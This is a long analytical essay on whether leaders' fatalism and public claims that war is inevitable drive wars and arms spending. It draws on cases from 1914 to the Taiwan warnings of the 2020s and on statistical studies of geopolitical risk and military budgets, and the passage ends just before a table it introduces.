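Tierney says no book, chapter or article in international relations had dealt with fatalism among leaders. He defines fatalism as the belief that one has little or no capacity to direct events, whether because of an enemy, God, luck or large historical forces. Moderately fatalistic leaders think circumstances leave them little room for action, and extremely fatalistic leaders think they have none.

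A leader's belief that war is inevitable can be accurate. A leader may also pretend to believe it, to excuse a risky war or to persuade an opponent that only the opponent can still back down. Tierney focuses on a different source of the belief, the wish to avoid responsibility. People tend to take credit for good results and blame circumstances for bad ones. A leader who may be about to cause a catastrophe finds relief in believing that nobody could have prevented it.

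From this he predicts that leaders will be more fatalistic about bad outcomes, such as a costly war, than about good ones, and that their fatalism will increase when they think the bad outcome is close. He also expects it to be more extreme in non-democratic governments, where the leader has too much power to be able to blame colleagues for a failure, critics cannot easily challenge the leader's excuses, and officers trained to plan for war often have more influence.

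Tierney tests the argument on two pairs of countries. One pair is Germany and Britain in July 1914, which score 2 and 8 on a common democracy scale from −10 to 10. Bethmann at first believed he could contain the crisis, but by late July he spoke of a fate greater than human power hanging over Europe and said that the stone had begun to roll. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, also feared a catastrophe, but he kept proposing conferences and told people that Britain was free to act as it chose.

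Tierney compares Japan with the United States in 1941. Under an American embargo, Japan was running out of oil and time. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, compared the decision for war to jumping from a high temple veranda with one's eyes closed. When a report found that Japan's war production was a tenth of America's, the army ordered every copy destroyed, without disputing the finding. President Roosevelt kept suggesting ways to avoid war, including a six-month truce and a loan to Japan. Tierney acknowledges that Britain and the United States probably had less control over events than their leaders imagined, while Germany and Japan could have stopped the wars but behaved as if they had no control.

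Tierney tries to separate sincere belief from rhetoric by asking whether leaders said the same things in private as in public, said them consistently, and acted on them. A leader who spoke of fate only in speeches and discussed his options freely in private would count against the theory. Tierney finds little evidence of such a contrast in Berlin or Tokyo.

The test is sensible, but it doesn't show what caused what. The political scientist Robert Jervis warns in *War and Misperception* (1988) that people sometimes develop beliefs to fit actions they have already taken. Tierney's theory makes this problem worse, because if fatalism protects leaders from guilt, it should be strongest after they have done the things they feel guilty about. In early July, when he still thought he was in control, Bethmann encouraged Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia. His fatalism came later, so it may have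 stopped him from reversing course, but it can't have caused that first decision.

Both pairs also ended in war, so they can't show how often fatalism is not followed by war. The War Council would make a useful comparison, because Germany remained at peace for another nineteen months after the army's most senior planner declared war unavoidable. Jervis also thinks the growing hostility between Japan and the United States before the war in 1941 mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its domination of China. If so, fatalism described Japan's dilemma more than it caused Japan's choice.

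Tierney calls the cases a "plausibility probe", an initial check on whether a theory deserves more research. His study explains why wars break out and leaves arms races to later work. He does suggest that fatalistic leaders may stop trying to avoid war and concentrate on preparing for it. He also thinks that armed forces gain from believing both that war is inevitable, which justifies their existence, and that they can control how it is fought, which strengthens their case for money. He doesn't compare budgets or troop numbers to test either suggestion.

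Judging by his own predictors of fatalism, the effect on arming could be small. Fatalism increases when war seems imminent, but governments decide on regiments and battleships years earlier, when leaders should still feel in control. The two countries whose leaders resisted fatalism also armed on a large scale. Britain ordered 42 capital ships in the nine years before the First World War, and Roosevelt was building up American forces in the Pacific while he looked for a compromise. These leaders armed because they thought strength might prevent a war or help them win it.

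### Why fatalism makes a preventive war attractive

A state that expects to become weaker seldom starts a preventive war for that reason alone. In 1905, Japan's defeat of Russia left France without a useful ally. Germany could have attacked France under favorable conditions, but it did not.

Tierney argues that a shrinking military advantage becomes dangerous when a leader also believes war is certain. To see why, suppose a government values lasting peace at 10, victory at 6 and defeat at −10, and has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10, or −0.4. The value of waiting depends on how likely a later war is and on the chance of winning it.

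| What the government expects if it waits | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| War is 50% likely, and the chance of winning falls to 30% | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| War is certain, and the chance of winning stays at 60% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| War is certain, and the chance of winning falls to 30% | −0.4 | −5.2 |

In the first case, the government is losing strength but still hopes for peace, so it waits. In the second, it considers war certain but gains nothing by attacking early. It has a reason to attack only when it expects both a war and a worse position later. With these numbers, it prefers to fight now if it thinks a later war is more than about 68 percent likely.

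Fatalism also makes it harder for a rising country to prevent an attack. The rising country has a strong reason to offer concessions until it is safe. But if the declining country thinks that war is certain, it will see the offers as an attempt to gain time. A leader who then attacks may feel that he has only decided when the war will start.

The same arithmetic shows that a country can arm instead of attacking. If new regiments raise the chance of winning a later war from 30 to 45 percent, the government attacks only when it thinks the later war is more than about 81 percent likely. A claim that war is inevitable may therefore lead a country to buy weapons while it has time and money, and tempt it to strike first when it runs out of either. Troop counts would measure only the arms buildup.

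German leaders did reason that war was better fought sooner than later. According to the foreign minister, Moltke saw no alternative in the spring of 1914 to a preventive war while Germany could still more or less pass the test. Bethmann later recalled the generals telling him that war was still possible without defeat "but not in two years" (Jarausch 2012, *The Illusion of Limited War*). He admitted in 1917 that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense".

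Historians disagree about whether Germany's fear was reasonable. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is a debate that covers this question. Marc Trachtenberg finds similar preventive thinking in Russia and France. Dale Copeland replies that Russia and France mobilised because they correctly saw that Germany was about to start a war, which is different from believing for years that one must come. Stephen Schuker says that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. Robert Jervis thinks the Germans had some reason to worry.

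This matters for the choice between the prophecy and threat accounts. If Schuker is right, German leaders treated a possible danger as a certain one, and years of talk about a coming struggle could help explain why. If Jervis is right, Russia's growth might have alarmed them even without such talk. 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014) attributes the outbreak of war in large part to German fears about Russian armaments, which is compatible with either view. Russia was adding troops, but German leaders were guessing when they assumed it intended to attack.

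### Did Europeans expect a great war?

Mommsen's argument would be weaker if most Europeans had not expected a great war, and there is good evidence that many didn't. Afflerbach (2012) is titled *The topos of improbable war in Europe before 1914* in direct reply to Mommsen's title. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) reports Afflerbach's observation that people may have concluded from the frequent war scares before 1914 that war was coming, but that there is just as much evidence that people learned from them to expect negotiation and restraint to prevent it.

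There were grounds for thinking war could be avoided. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among scholars of the war's origins, lists crises in 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, all of which the great powers settled without fighting each other. The newspaper column in Papers Past that announced the French three-year plan also carried a statement from the Austrian premier, who said there was a well-founded hope that tension in Europe would soon ease.

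Not all German citizens accepted what the Army League told them. In the last days of July 1914, about 750,000 members and supporters of the Social Democratic Party took part in protests against war, according to Morgan-Owen. Historians have largely abandoned the older view that populations welcomed the war. This is evidence that claims that war was inevitable had not convinced the German public, but it is much weaker evidence that they had not convinced a small group around the Kaiser. A few men decided on war in 1914, and the Reichstag had no say in the declaration.

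Mulligan (2019), in *Armageddon*, finds that political and diplomatic elites expected a general war to bring revolution, chaos and impoverishment. This gave them a strong reason to keep the peace, and for years they did. But Mulligan also describes a fatalist logic in July 1914, in which leaders recognised the disaster ahead and neither wanted war nor felt able to stop it. They could have considered a great war unlikely for most of the decade and unavoidable only in the last week of peace. If so, their fatalism came too late to explain the army laws.

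When Jervis writes that "statesmen are rarely fatalistic", he means that governments facing a growing power usually resist it instead of giving in. This does not contradict Tierney, though it seems to out of context. Jervis says in the same article that Germany and Austria-Hungary attacked in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them. Arming is one way of resisting, so Moltke was not a fatalist in this sense. He thought that war was certain but that Germany could still win it, which is why he kept asking for more men.

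## Governments that adopted or dropped an official expectation of war

In August 1919, the British Cabinet told its armed forces to assume that the British Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Several other governments have since changed their official expectation of war, and we know when they did, so we can compare how they armed before and after. Because some of these expectations were secret, the cases often test the effect of belief rather than of public speech. But if a government's own belief hardly changes how much it arms, an outsider's claim is unlikely to affect arming much by changing that belief.

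### Britain's Ten Year Rule

The assumption became known as the Ten Year Rule and was meant to help the Treasury cut spending. In July 1928 Churchill, by then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the British Cabinet to make it permanent. Under the Cabinet's minute on the decision, *The Basis of Service Estimates*, the forces were to assume "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", subject to review. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had conquered Manchuria and attacked Shanghai.

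The figures below come from *Interwar*, a history of the British and Commonwealth armies between the wars.

| Financial year | Total defence spending (£ million) | Army (£ million) | Official expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–25 | 114.7 | 44.8 | No great war for ten years |
| 1927–28 | 117.4 | 44.2 | The same |
| 1930–31 | 110.5 | 40.2 | The same, now renewed automatically |
| 1932–33 | 103.0 | 35.9 | Rule dropped just before the year began |
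| 1934–35 | 113.9 | 39.7 | Planners name Germany as the "ultimate" potential enemy |
| 1936–37 | 186.1 | 54.8 | Cabinet has approved formal rearmament |
| 1938–39 | 382.5 | 121.4 | Rearmament has full priority |

The rule had less effect on budgets than is commonly believed. Army spending fell from £974 million in 1918–19 to £45.4 million in 1922–23, but any government would have demobilised after a world war. Total defence spending fell by 12 percent between 1927–28 and 1932–33, when the Treasury was applying the rule most firmly, but the Depression would have caused some of that fall anyway. Defence spending fell from 2.9 percent of the economy in 1927–28 to 2.7 percent in 1930–31, and then stayed at 2.8 percent until 1935.

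Dropping the rule had even less effect at first. Spending was lowest in the year that began about a week after the Cabinet cancelled the rule, because ministers warned the forces not to treat the decision as permission to spend more. Two years later, spending had risen by only 11 percent.

The rule did more damage to weapons and factories. According to *Introductory*, the opening chapter of a history of British war production, the three services spent about £23 million a year on armaments between 1923 and 1933, roughly a fifth of their budgets. The army's share was about £2 million. In 1936 the army had 375 tanks, 304 of them officially obsolete, and a year later it was using wooden dummies in place of heavier tanks on manoeuvres. Britain had at least four great armament firms in 1913 and only one in 1934. The aircraft maker Westland at one point tried to survive by making steel beer barrels.

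But the rule was not the only cause of this decline. Naval treaties limited the fleet, and shipyards lost half their workers mainly because merchants had stopped ordering ships. Spending on aircraft and other air force equipment rose in the late 1920s, from £4.9 million in 1923–24 to £8.9 million in 1930–31. The government had decided in 1923 on a home air force of 52 squadrons, but it had only 42 by the beginning of 1934.

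### Why British rearmament lagged

A Cabinet can quickly stop assuming peace, but designing weapons and training the people who make them takes years. The British army chose the Bren light machine gun in 1933 and received the first British-made ones at the end of 1937. It had designs for a modern anti-tank gun in the early 1930s but did not order any until December 1935, and the first arrived in April 1937.

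Money was also short. In 1934 planners recommended an expeditionary force for the Continent. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, accepted that Britain needed one but spread the army's programme over a longer period, because he didn't expect Germany to be ready for war within five years. Planners later asked for more, but industry lacked skilled workers and machine tools, so the government prioritised the air force as a deterrent.

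The Treasury then limited the pace of rearmament to protect the economy. This policy was known as "rationing", according to the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* says that in the defence review of 1937–38, ministers thought the prospect of a long war might deter Germany, but Britain could win such a war only if it remained solvent. They therefore called economic stability "a fourth arm of defence". Rearmament also took factories away from exports, which Britain needed to pay for imports.

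For several years British leaders expected more danger than their budgets suggest, and spending rose sharply only as German forces grew. According to *Interwar*, German military spending rose from 750 million marks in 1933 to 4.1 billion in 1934 and 17.2 billion in 1938. British spending rose much more slowly at first but reached 7.7 percent of national income in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, which calls this the largest peacetime rise in British history. This sequence fits the explanation that German rearmament drove British spending better than the explanation that the expectation of war did.

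### The cost of wrongly expecting peace

The Ten Year Rule is a useful warning to anyone who wants governments to stop predicting wars, because denying a real danger can also do harm. But its forecast of ten years without a major war was wrong for only part of the time it was in force. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the forecast was correct whenever officials made it before September 1929. It was wrong for the rule's last two and a half years, and even then war was more than seven years away. The mistake in the 1928 version was to keep moving the ten-year period forward, so the date by which the forces had to be ready never got any closer.

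*Interwar* quotes the Cabinet Secretary in December 1938, who saw little wrong with the scale of British preparations but wished "we had started rearming a year earlier". By early 1940 Britain and France were building more tanks and aircraft than Germany. Historians now broadly agree that the two allies had enough equipment to avoid the defeat of 1940, so the rule can't have been its main cause.

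An earlier start to rearmament might also have changed when the war began. According to a History News Network essay, Hitler attacked Poland in 1939 partly because he saw he was losing the arms race. Faster British rearmament might have deterred him, but might instead have led him to attack sooner. Many politicians concluded that war had come because the democracies armed too little, and Maiolo notes that this belief became a justification for aggressive policies in the early Cold War.

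### Stalin's speech of February 1946

On 9 February 1946, Stalin told an audience in Moscow's Bolshoi Theatre that the Second World War had been the inevitable result of modern capitalism. He argued in *Speech before Meeting of Voters in the Stalin Electoral District* (Stalin, 1946) that capitalist countries short of raw materials and markets try to take them by force, so the capitalist world splits into two hostile camps and war breaks out. He wanted to triple prewar industrial output and produce 60 million tons of steel a year so that the Soviet Union would be safe "against all contingencies". He thought this might take three more five-year plans, if not more.

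Some Americans took this as a forecast of war with the United States, and the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas called it a declaration of a third world war. Resis (1988), in *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War 1945-1946*, thinks they misread it. He reads Stalin as expecting the next war to start between capitalist states, probably the United States and Britain, and the Soviet Union to stay out of it for at least fifteen years. Resis partly infers this, and admits that Stalin didn't say it explicitly until 1952. But George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, also saw that Stalin mainly expected capitalists to fight one another.

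The American government took a harder line towards the Soviet Union within days of Stalin's speech. The speech can't have been the main reason, because the two governments were already arguing about Eastern Europe, Turkey, Germany and Soviet troops in Iran. It also didn't lead the United States to rearm, even if many officials believed that Stalin had announced a world war. Time's *Background For War* reports that the defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked for about $18 billion for fiscal 1950 and got $13.3 billion.

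The Soviet belief that war was inevitable left leaders a good deal of room to decide how much to arm. In the same election campaign, two of Stalin's possible successors disagreed about the next five-year plan. Georgy Malenkov stressed heavy industry and defence, while Andrei Zhdanov wanted to expand consumer goods quickly. Both accepted Lenin's doctrine that capitalism produces wars, but Zhdanov thought the wartime alliance might survive. Stalin's speech promised steel, but also "special attention" to consumer goods.

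### NSC-68 and the Korean War

NSC-68 was a secret policy paper that a group led by Paul Nitze, a State Department official, finished in April 1950. It warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough atomic bombs to do devastating damage in a surprise attack, and planners came to treat 1954 as the year of greatest danger. The paper did not say war was inevitable, and it rejected preventive war. It called for a large increase in nuclear and conventional forces but did not estimate the cost.

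President Truman was trying to cut military spending, so he asked what the programme proposed in NSC 68 would cost (Council on Foreign Relations, *TWE Remembers NSC 68*). He had not approved the paper when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, 2000). In May he had sent Congress the lowest military budget proposed since 1945, and he asked his defense secretary to look for another $500 million in cuts.

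The Korean War changed this almost immediately. According to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*, the defence budget rose from $13 billion in 1950 to $48 billion a year later and peaked at $60 billion in 1952, then fell to $47 billion in 1953. These are the sums Congress authorised, which took time to spend. In a budget letter of April 1951, Truman put appropriations for fiscal 1951 at $47.6 billion but actual spending at $19.4 billion. For the following year he asked for $60.7 billion and expected to spend $39.5 billion. Comparing actual spending just before and after the invasion would therefore greatly understate the change in policy.

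Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, argues that Truman made the crucial decisions between 25 June and 19 September 1950. Other historians date the change to the spring, when officials were writing NSC-68, and emphasise the beliefs that led them to write it. Ojserkis's dates are more persuasive, because Truman was still looking for further cuts in May, which he would hardly have done if he had accepted the paper's conclusions in April. The invasion came only ten weeks after the paper, and the programme might eventually have received some money without a war, but nothing in the budget suggests that this was about to happen.

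Truman gave conflicting accounts of whether the United States would have built up its military without the Korean War. In 1951, while defending his budget request to Congress, he said that he would have increased military spending anyway, though "no doubt in smaller measure". In January 1953 he told a journalist that the United States would have "completely disarmed" if Stalin had not made the mistake of allowing the invasion. The second account exaggerates, but it is closer to the record before June 1950.

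The Korean War probably accounts for most of the size and timing of the increase, and NSC-68 for much of what the money bought. The armed forces grew from 1.5 to 3.3 million, but most of the new forces were not for Korea, where the American commander had to manage without large reinforcements. The government sent four more divisions to Europe and paid for long-range bombers and more nuclear weapons, in line with a later version of the paper. Ojserkis also says the build-up was a response to the Soviet army's strength in Europe, and that Korea mattered because it made Truman think Stalin was willing to let an ally use force.

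Talk of inevitable war may have sped up the programme once it was under way. In December 1950, with Chinese troops driving the Americans south, the CIA reported that Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, had told the East German ambassador that a third world war was inevitable unless one side left Korea. Two days later Truman wrote in his diary, "It looks like World War III is here." Officials then moved the date for completing the build-up from mid-1954 to mid-1952. But the battlefield defeat was enough to explain the president's alarm, and Zhou's prediction was conditional.

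According to Ojserkis, the Soviet Union began its own build-up in 1950–51, so this was an arms race. American spending settled at a high level after the fighting ended in 1953. The reason for the emergency had gone, but the United States now had troops and allies around the world, as well as a better-armed rival.

### Khrushchev drops the doctrine of inevitable war

In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, told the Communist Party's Twentieth Congress that war was no longer "fatalistically inevitable". He argued that the socialist countries and their supporters were now strong enough to prevent it. This publicly reversed the doctrine that Stalin had reaffirmed four years earlier.

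Soviet troop numbers did fall sharply, from 5.76 million in 1955 to 3.62 million at the start of 1960, by Khrushchev's figures. However, the government had announced the first 640,000 of these cuts, or 30 percent, in August 1955, six months before the speech. The new doctrine can't have caused those cuts unless Khrushchev already believed it in private. He also had practical reasons for reducing the army. The Korean War had ended, soldiers were expensive, and the low birth rate of the war years was about to leave factories short of young workers.

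Khrushchev kept arming after he dropped the doctrine that war was inevitable. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and set up a separate missile force in December 1959. Khrushchev said that missiles made large armies unnecessary, so cutting troops and building missiles were parts of the same policy. Judging the new doctrine by troop numbers alone would therefore make it seem to have reduced arming much more than it did. In January 1960 he announced another cut of 1.2 million men, but he suspended it in 1961 during the Berlin crisis, without returning to the old doctrine.

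### The missile gap

The missile test, and the launch of the satellite Sputnik two months later, led American politicians, journalists and air force officers to claim that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a difference they called the "missile gap". This was a claim about an arms race, and few of the people who made it said that war was certain.

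| Date | Soviet intercontinental missiles, as seen by American intelligence |
|---|---|
| 1957–58 | About 500 possible in the early 1960s |
| Early 1960 | Roughly 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union seems to have had no more than about six intercontinental missiles in 1961, when the United States already had several times as many. Khrushchev had helped create the American overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. His words did affect the United States, but as false evidence of Soviet weapons rather than as a prediction of war.

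President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed and restrained total military spending, though he funded the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In March 1961 he raised the planned Polaris force from 19 submarines to 29 and doubled Minuteman production capacity. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines.

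The claim was discredited long before this programme was complete. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, and the September estimate largely settled the question. Yet the government still bought more missiles than it had planned in 1961. The pretext account predicts this, and the air force had wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen. But officials also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and the Berlin crisis gave them a new reason to spend. The false claim probably made the build-up faster and larger at the start, while other pressures kept it going.

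The Soviet Union then built the force that Americans had wrongly said it was building, and had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1970s. This resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the American build-up gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to catch up. But they might have wanted such a force anyway, and their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave them another reason to build it.

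### China's expectation of war, 1964 to 1985

Mao Zedong went further than any of these leaders in reorganising an economy around an expected war. From 1964 China moved much of its industrial investment to remote inland provinces, where factories would be harder to bomb or capture. The programme, called the Third Front, took roughly two-fifths of the state's capital investment between 1964 and 1980. Chinese leaders told the country to prepare for an early, large-scale nuclear war.

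China had reasons to fear an invasion. The United States was escalating the war in neighbouring Vietnam in 1964, and Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969. But the invasion never came. China had spent enormous sums on the Third Front, and many of the factories were badly placed for peacetime business. Britain made the opposite error with the Ten Year Rule, when it saved money by assuming peace and then had to rearm in a hurry. A defender of the Third Front could argue that it helped to deter an attack, and that can't be ruled out.

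On 4 June 1985, Deng Xiaoping told China's Central Military Commission that a large-scale world war might not occur for a fairly long time. At the same meeting China's leaders announced a cut of one million troops, from about 4.2 million to 3.2 million, which the army completed by 1987. This looks like the clearest case of a government disarming because it had stopped expecting war.

The order of events suggests that the new doctrine mainly justified a troop cut that Deng had wanted for a decade. He had complained in 1975 that the army was bloated, and in March 1980 he called for a smaller force that could fight better. Military spending had already fallen from about 17 percent of the state budget in 1979, the year of China's war with Vietnam, to about 10 percent in 1985. Deng wanted the money for economic growth, and relations with Moscow had been improving since 1982. The doctrine may also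 have made the cut larger, because generals who had spent twenty years preparing for an early war would have found it hard to defend their divisions once the leadership said that no such war was coming.

China's later record is also evidence against a strong effect. From 1989 its official military budget grew by more than 10% in most years, although its leaders did not return to predicting a world war.

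| Date | Change of expectation | Change in arming | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1919 and 1928 | No great war for ten years, renewed automatically from 1928 | £117.4 million in 1927–28, £103.0 million in 1932–33 | Demobilisation, then the Depression |
| Britain, March 1932 | Assumption dropped | £113.9 million in 1934–35, £382.5 million in 1938–39 | German rearmament |
| United States, February 1946 | Some officials read Stalin's speech as a forecast of war | No build-up before 1950 | Other disputes with Moscow explain the harder diplomacy |
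| United States, April 1950 | NSC-68 warns of danger by 1954 | No increase before June; then from $13 billion to $48 billion in a year | The Korean War |
| Soviet Union, February 1956 | War no longer inevitable | From 5.76 million troops in 1955 to 3.62 million in 1960, but more missiles | Cuts began in 1955; need for workers; reliance on missiles |
| United States, 1957–61 | Claims of a missile gap | More Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles from 1961 | Fear of surprise attack, air force demands, Berlin |
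| China, 1964 | Early, large-scale war expected | About two-fifths of state investment goes inland by 1980 | Vietnam War; border clashes with the Soviet Union |
| China, June 1985 | No large-scale war for a fairly long time | From 4.2 to 3.2 million troops by 1987 | Cuts planned since 1975; economic priorities; better relations with Moscow |

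## Statistics on threat, talk and military budgets

Britain dropped its Ten Year Rule during a depression, and the United States paid for NSC-68's programme only after an invasion. In single cases like these, something other than talk of war can always explain the budget. Statistical studies compare hundreds of budgets, so the effects of a depression in one country and a border war in another tend to average out. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of real danger, because real danger nearly always accompanies talk of war.

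No published study seems to have counted public statements that war is inevitable, or measured hostile official language of any kind, and then tracked military budgets. The closest studies either estimate the level of danger without looking at what anyone said, or count newspaper articles that mix statements with news of weapons and events.

### How much spending rises with danger

In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) used conditions such as trade, distance, relative power and democracy to estimate each country's chance of a fatal military dispute with another state. They then tested how well this risk predicted military spending in 165 countries between 1950 and 2000, allowing for national income, actual fighting and the spending of friends and rivals. When the risk rose by one percentage point, spending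 rose by about 3 percent.

A country whose risk went from 2 to 7 percent would therefore spend about 16 percent more, even if nobody publicly claimed that conflict was inevitable. This is good evidence for the threat account's claim that danger causes arming.

Nordhaus and his colleagues estimated risk from the outside and didn't measure what ministers believed. Their result therefore doesn't show that ministers would spend 16 percent more if a speech persuaded them that a 2 percent risk was really 7 percent. The 3 percent rule is also no guide to what happens when someone thinks war is certain, because a risk of 100 percent is so far outside the usual range.

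### Threats of war in the newspapers

In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) measured danger as the press reported it. They searched about 25 million newspaper articles published since 1900 and calculated the monthly share that mentioned wars, terrorism or international tension. They counted threats separately from acts. An article counts as a war threat if a word such as "war" or "conflict" appears within two words of one such as "fear", "risk", "brink" or "inevitable". It counts as an act if "war" appears within two words of one such as "began" or "declared".

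The index therefore picks up claims that war is inevitable, but it can't isolate them, because it counts "war inevitable", "war not inevitable" and "war risk" equally.

About 44 percent of the threats index comes from a category for military build-ups, which covers articles that contain words such as "troops" or "missile" along with "buildup", "blockade" or "mobilize". If a government announces new forces and newspapers report it, the index rises. So if the index and military spending rise together, this may be partly because the index counts news about that spending.

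The outbreak of war in 1914 looks largely unexpected in the index, while threats rose sharply during the Czechoslovak crisis of September 1938, a year before the Second World War began. The 1914 result fits Afflerbach's view that many people thought a great war improbable. But the index for those years uses three American newspapers, which could not have reported what Moltke told the Kaiser in private.

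Caldara and Iacoviello also compared the full index with a measure of news about future American military spending. The correlation was fairly weak, at 0.29 from 1900 to 2016. The index was above its average 15 of the 16 times that expected spending jumped by more than 5 percent of national income, but it often rose without such a jump.

### Do threats alone raise spending?

The most relevant result comes from *Do geopolitical risks raise or lower inflation?* (Caldara, Conlisk and colleagues, 2026), which uses the index with data on 43 countries from 1900 to 2023. It uses a vector autoregression, which predicts each year's figures from those of the year before, to follow what happened after an unexpected rise in threats or acts.

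After a rise in acts of war, military spending went up. After a rise in threats alone, shortages increased, non-military government spending rose gradually and the money supply grew slightly faster. The reported effects of threats don't include higher military spending. If that is right, talk of war usually has little effect on military budgets unless a war follows.

However, threats and acts often rise in the same year, and the researchers attribute the overlap to acts. In a year like 1939, eight months of talk about war would be attributed largely to the war that began in September. Caldara and colleagues warn that yearly data make the two hard to separate. Their result therefore mostly reflects years in which newspapers reported more danger than the fighting explained. It is some evidence against a large effect of talk in those years, but it provides little evidence about talk that comes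 just before a war.

Other studies of the index disagree about whether geopolitical risk affects military spending at all. *Is Geopolitical Risk a Reason or Excuse for Bigger Military Expenditures?* tests whether past changes in either one help to predict the other, using data from 1993 to 2020. Risk predicted spending in seven countries, including the United States, India and South Korea. Spending predicted risk in five, including Britain, Israel and Taiwan, and Russia was in both groups. Spending could predict risk because of a security dilemma, or because the index counts news of build-ups. The study also has only 28 yearly figures for each country.

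*Geopolitical Risk and Military Spending* corrects the methods of an earlier study and finds that the geopolitical risk index has a statistically significant effect on military spending only in the United States. One likely reason is that the index mainly reflects American views. Indices built from German, Russian and Ukrainian sources gave significant effects or at least more precise estimates. This makes sense, because a German budget should depend on what German officials and voters think. A study of claims about Taiwan would need Chinese newspapers and official statements as well as American ones.

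### Arms races in long rivalries

Political scientists have also compiled lists of arms races, mainly to find out whether they lead to war. Many early studies looked only at countries already in a military dispute. They left out any arms race that had deterred a dispute, so they could not have found deterrence even if it was common. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) dealt with this by studying pairs of rivals whether or not a dispute occurred. They found that disputes and wars were more likely when the rivals were racing.

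In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl examined how much of this link was due to rivalry. Long-standing rivals have more arms races than other countries and also fight more wars. They found that arms races were associated with a higher risk of war, but mainly between such rivals.

Any study of talk has the same problem, because politicians rarely announce that war with a friendly country is inevitable. Comparing countries with and without such claims would mostly mean comparing rivals with friends. It would be better to compare the same two rivals in years with and without the claims.

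In a later article, *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, Rider questions whether threat alone explains why rivals race. Arms races are expensive, so two governments that know each other's strength and determination should prefer to settle their dispute before racing. He argues that they race when they are uncertain about each other and have something important to fight over. Public claims that war is inevitable might therefore contribute to a race by making each side less sure that the other would accept a bargain. Rider's data fit his argument, but he didn't test the effect of such claims.

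### Talk and spending have the same causes

A made-up example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Suppose there are 100 rivalries, 50 dangerous and 50 calm. Military spending grows by 8 percent a year in the dangerous ones and 2 percent in the calm ones. In 40 of the dangerous rivalries and 10 of the calm ones, politicians say that war is inevitable, but their words have no effect on spending.

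Average growth is then 6.8 percent where politicians make the claim and 3.2 percent where they don't. The claim appears to add 3.6 percentage points, although it has no effect.

The difference would disappear if a researcher compared dangerous rivalries only with other dangerous ones, but this requires knowing which rivalries are dangerous. If the researcher classifies a quarter of them wrongly, the claim still appears to add about 3.0 points. Nobody measures the danger of war very accurately, so a study that "controls for threat" can still find a large effect of talk where there is none.

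Removing everything that the estimated risk of war explains can also make a researcher understate a speech's effect. If the speech makes a rival cut trade, and the loss of trade raises the estimated risk, the researcher removes part of the speech's real effect too.

Budget timing also makes it hard to tell whether warnings of war affect spending. The Pentagon starts planning a budget about two years before the money becomes available. A general who warns of war while defending next year's request may be describing a decision the department has already made. Spending would then rise after the speech and look like its result. Or the speech might change a plan whose money appears only three years later, when another crisis is in the news and may look like the cause.

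### How to get round the problem

A better study would use changes in spending plans instead of actual spending. Many defence ministries publish plans covering the next several years. Researchers could compare the last plan before a claim with the first one officials drew up after it, and separately record any new weapons, deployments or intelligence reports that became public in between.

Researchers would also need claims whose publicity depended partly on chance. Two officers might give similar warnings, one on a quiet day and the other on the day an earthquake abroad filled the front pages. If the quiet-day warnings were followed by larger increases in military budgets, the danger itself would be unlikely to explain the difference, because the earthquake wouldn't change the rival's plans. Researchers could make a similar comparison using local newspapers, testing whether legislators whose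 voters read about the warning were more likely to vote for weapons.

The kind of weapons bought would also help distinguish between the accounts. Someone who expects a war within five years needs ammunition and repairs now, and has little use for a submarine that will enter service in twelve years. If claims that give a date for the war led only to more long-term shipbuilding, that would favour the pretext account.

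Such a study would need a lot of data. Suppose yearly growth in military budgets typically varies by about 4 percentage points for all sorts of reasons. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point effect, researchers would need about 250 budgets that followed a well-publicised claim and 250 that didn't. A single budget that followed an admiral's testimony can't show whether such claims affect spending, though it can rule out a very large effect.

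### American warnings about Taiwan

On 9 March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the Chinese threat to Taiwan would become manifest "in the next six years". People soon treated 2027 as a likely date for an invasion, though Davidson had not said that war was certain. He was also asking Congress for about $27 billion over six years for forces in the Pacific, so his warning may have been a pretext for more spending.

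General Mike Minihan, who ran the US Air Force's transport and refuelling command, went further in a memo to his officers that leaked in January 2023. He wrote that he hoped he was wrong, but "my gut tells me we will fight in 2025." The Pentagon said the memo did not represent its view.

The table compares these statements with the total national defence budget in Congress's yearly authorisation acts and with the growth China announced for its military budget. Neither column allows for inflation. Each American financial year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

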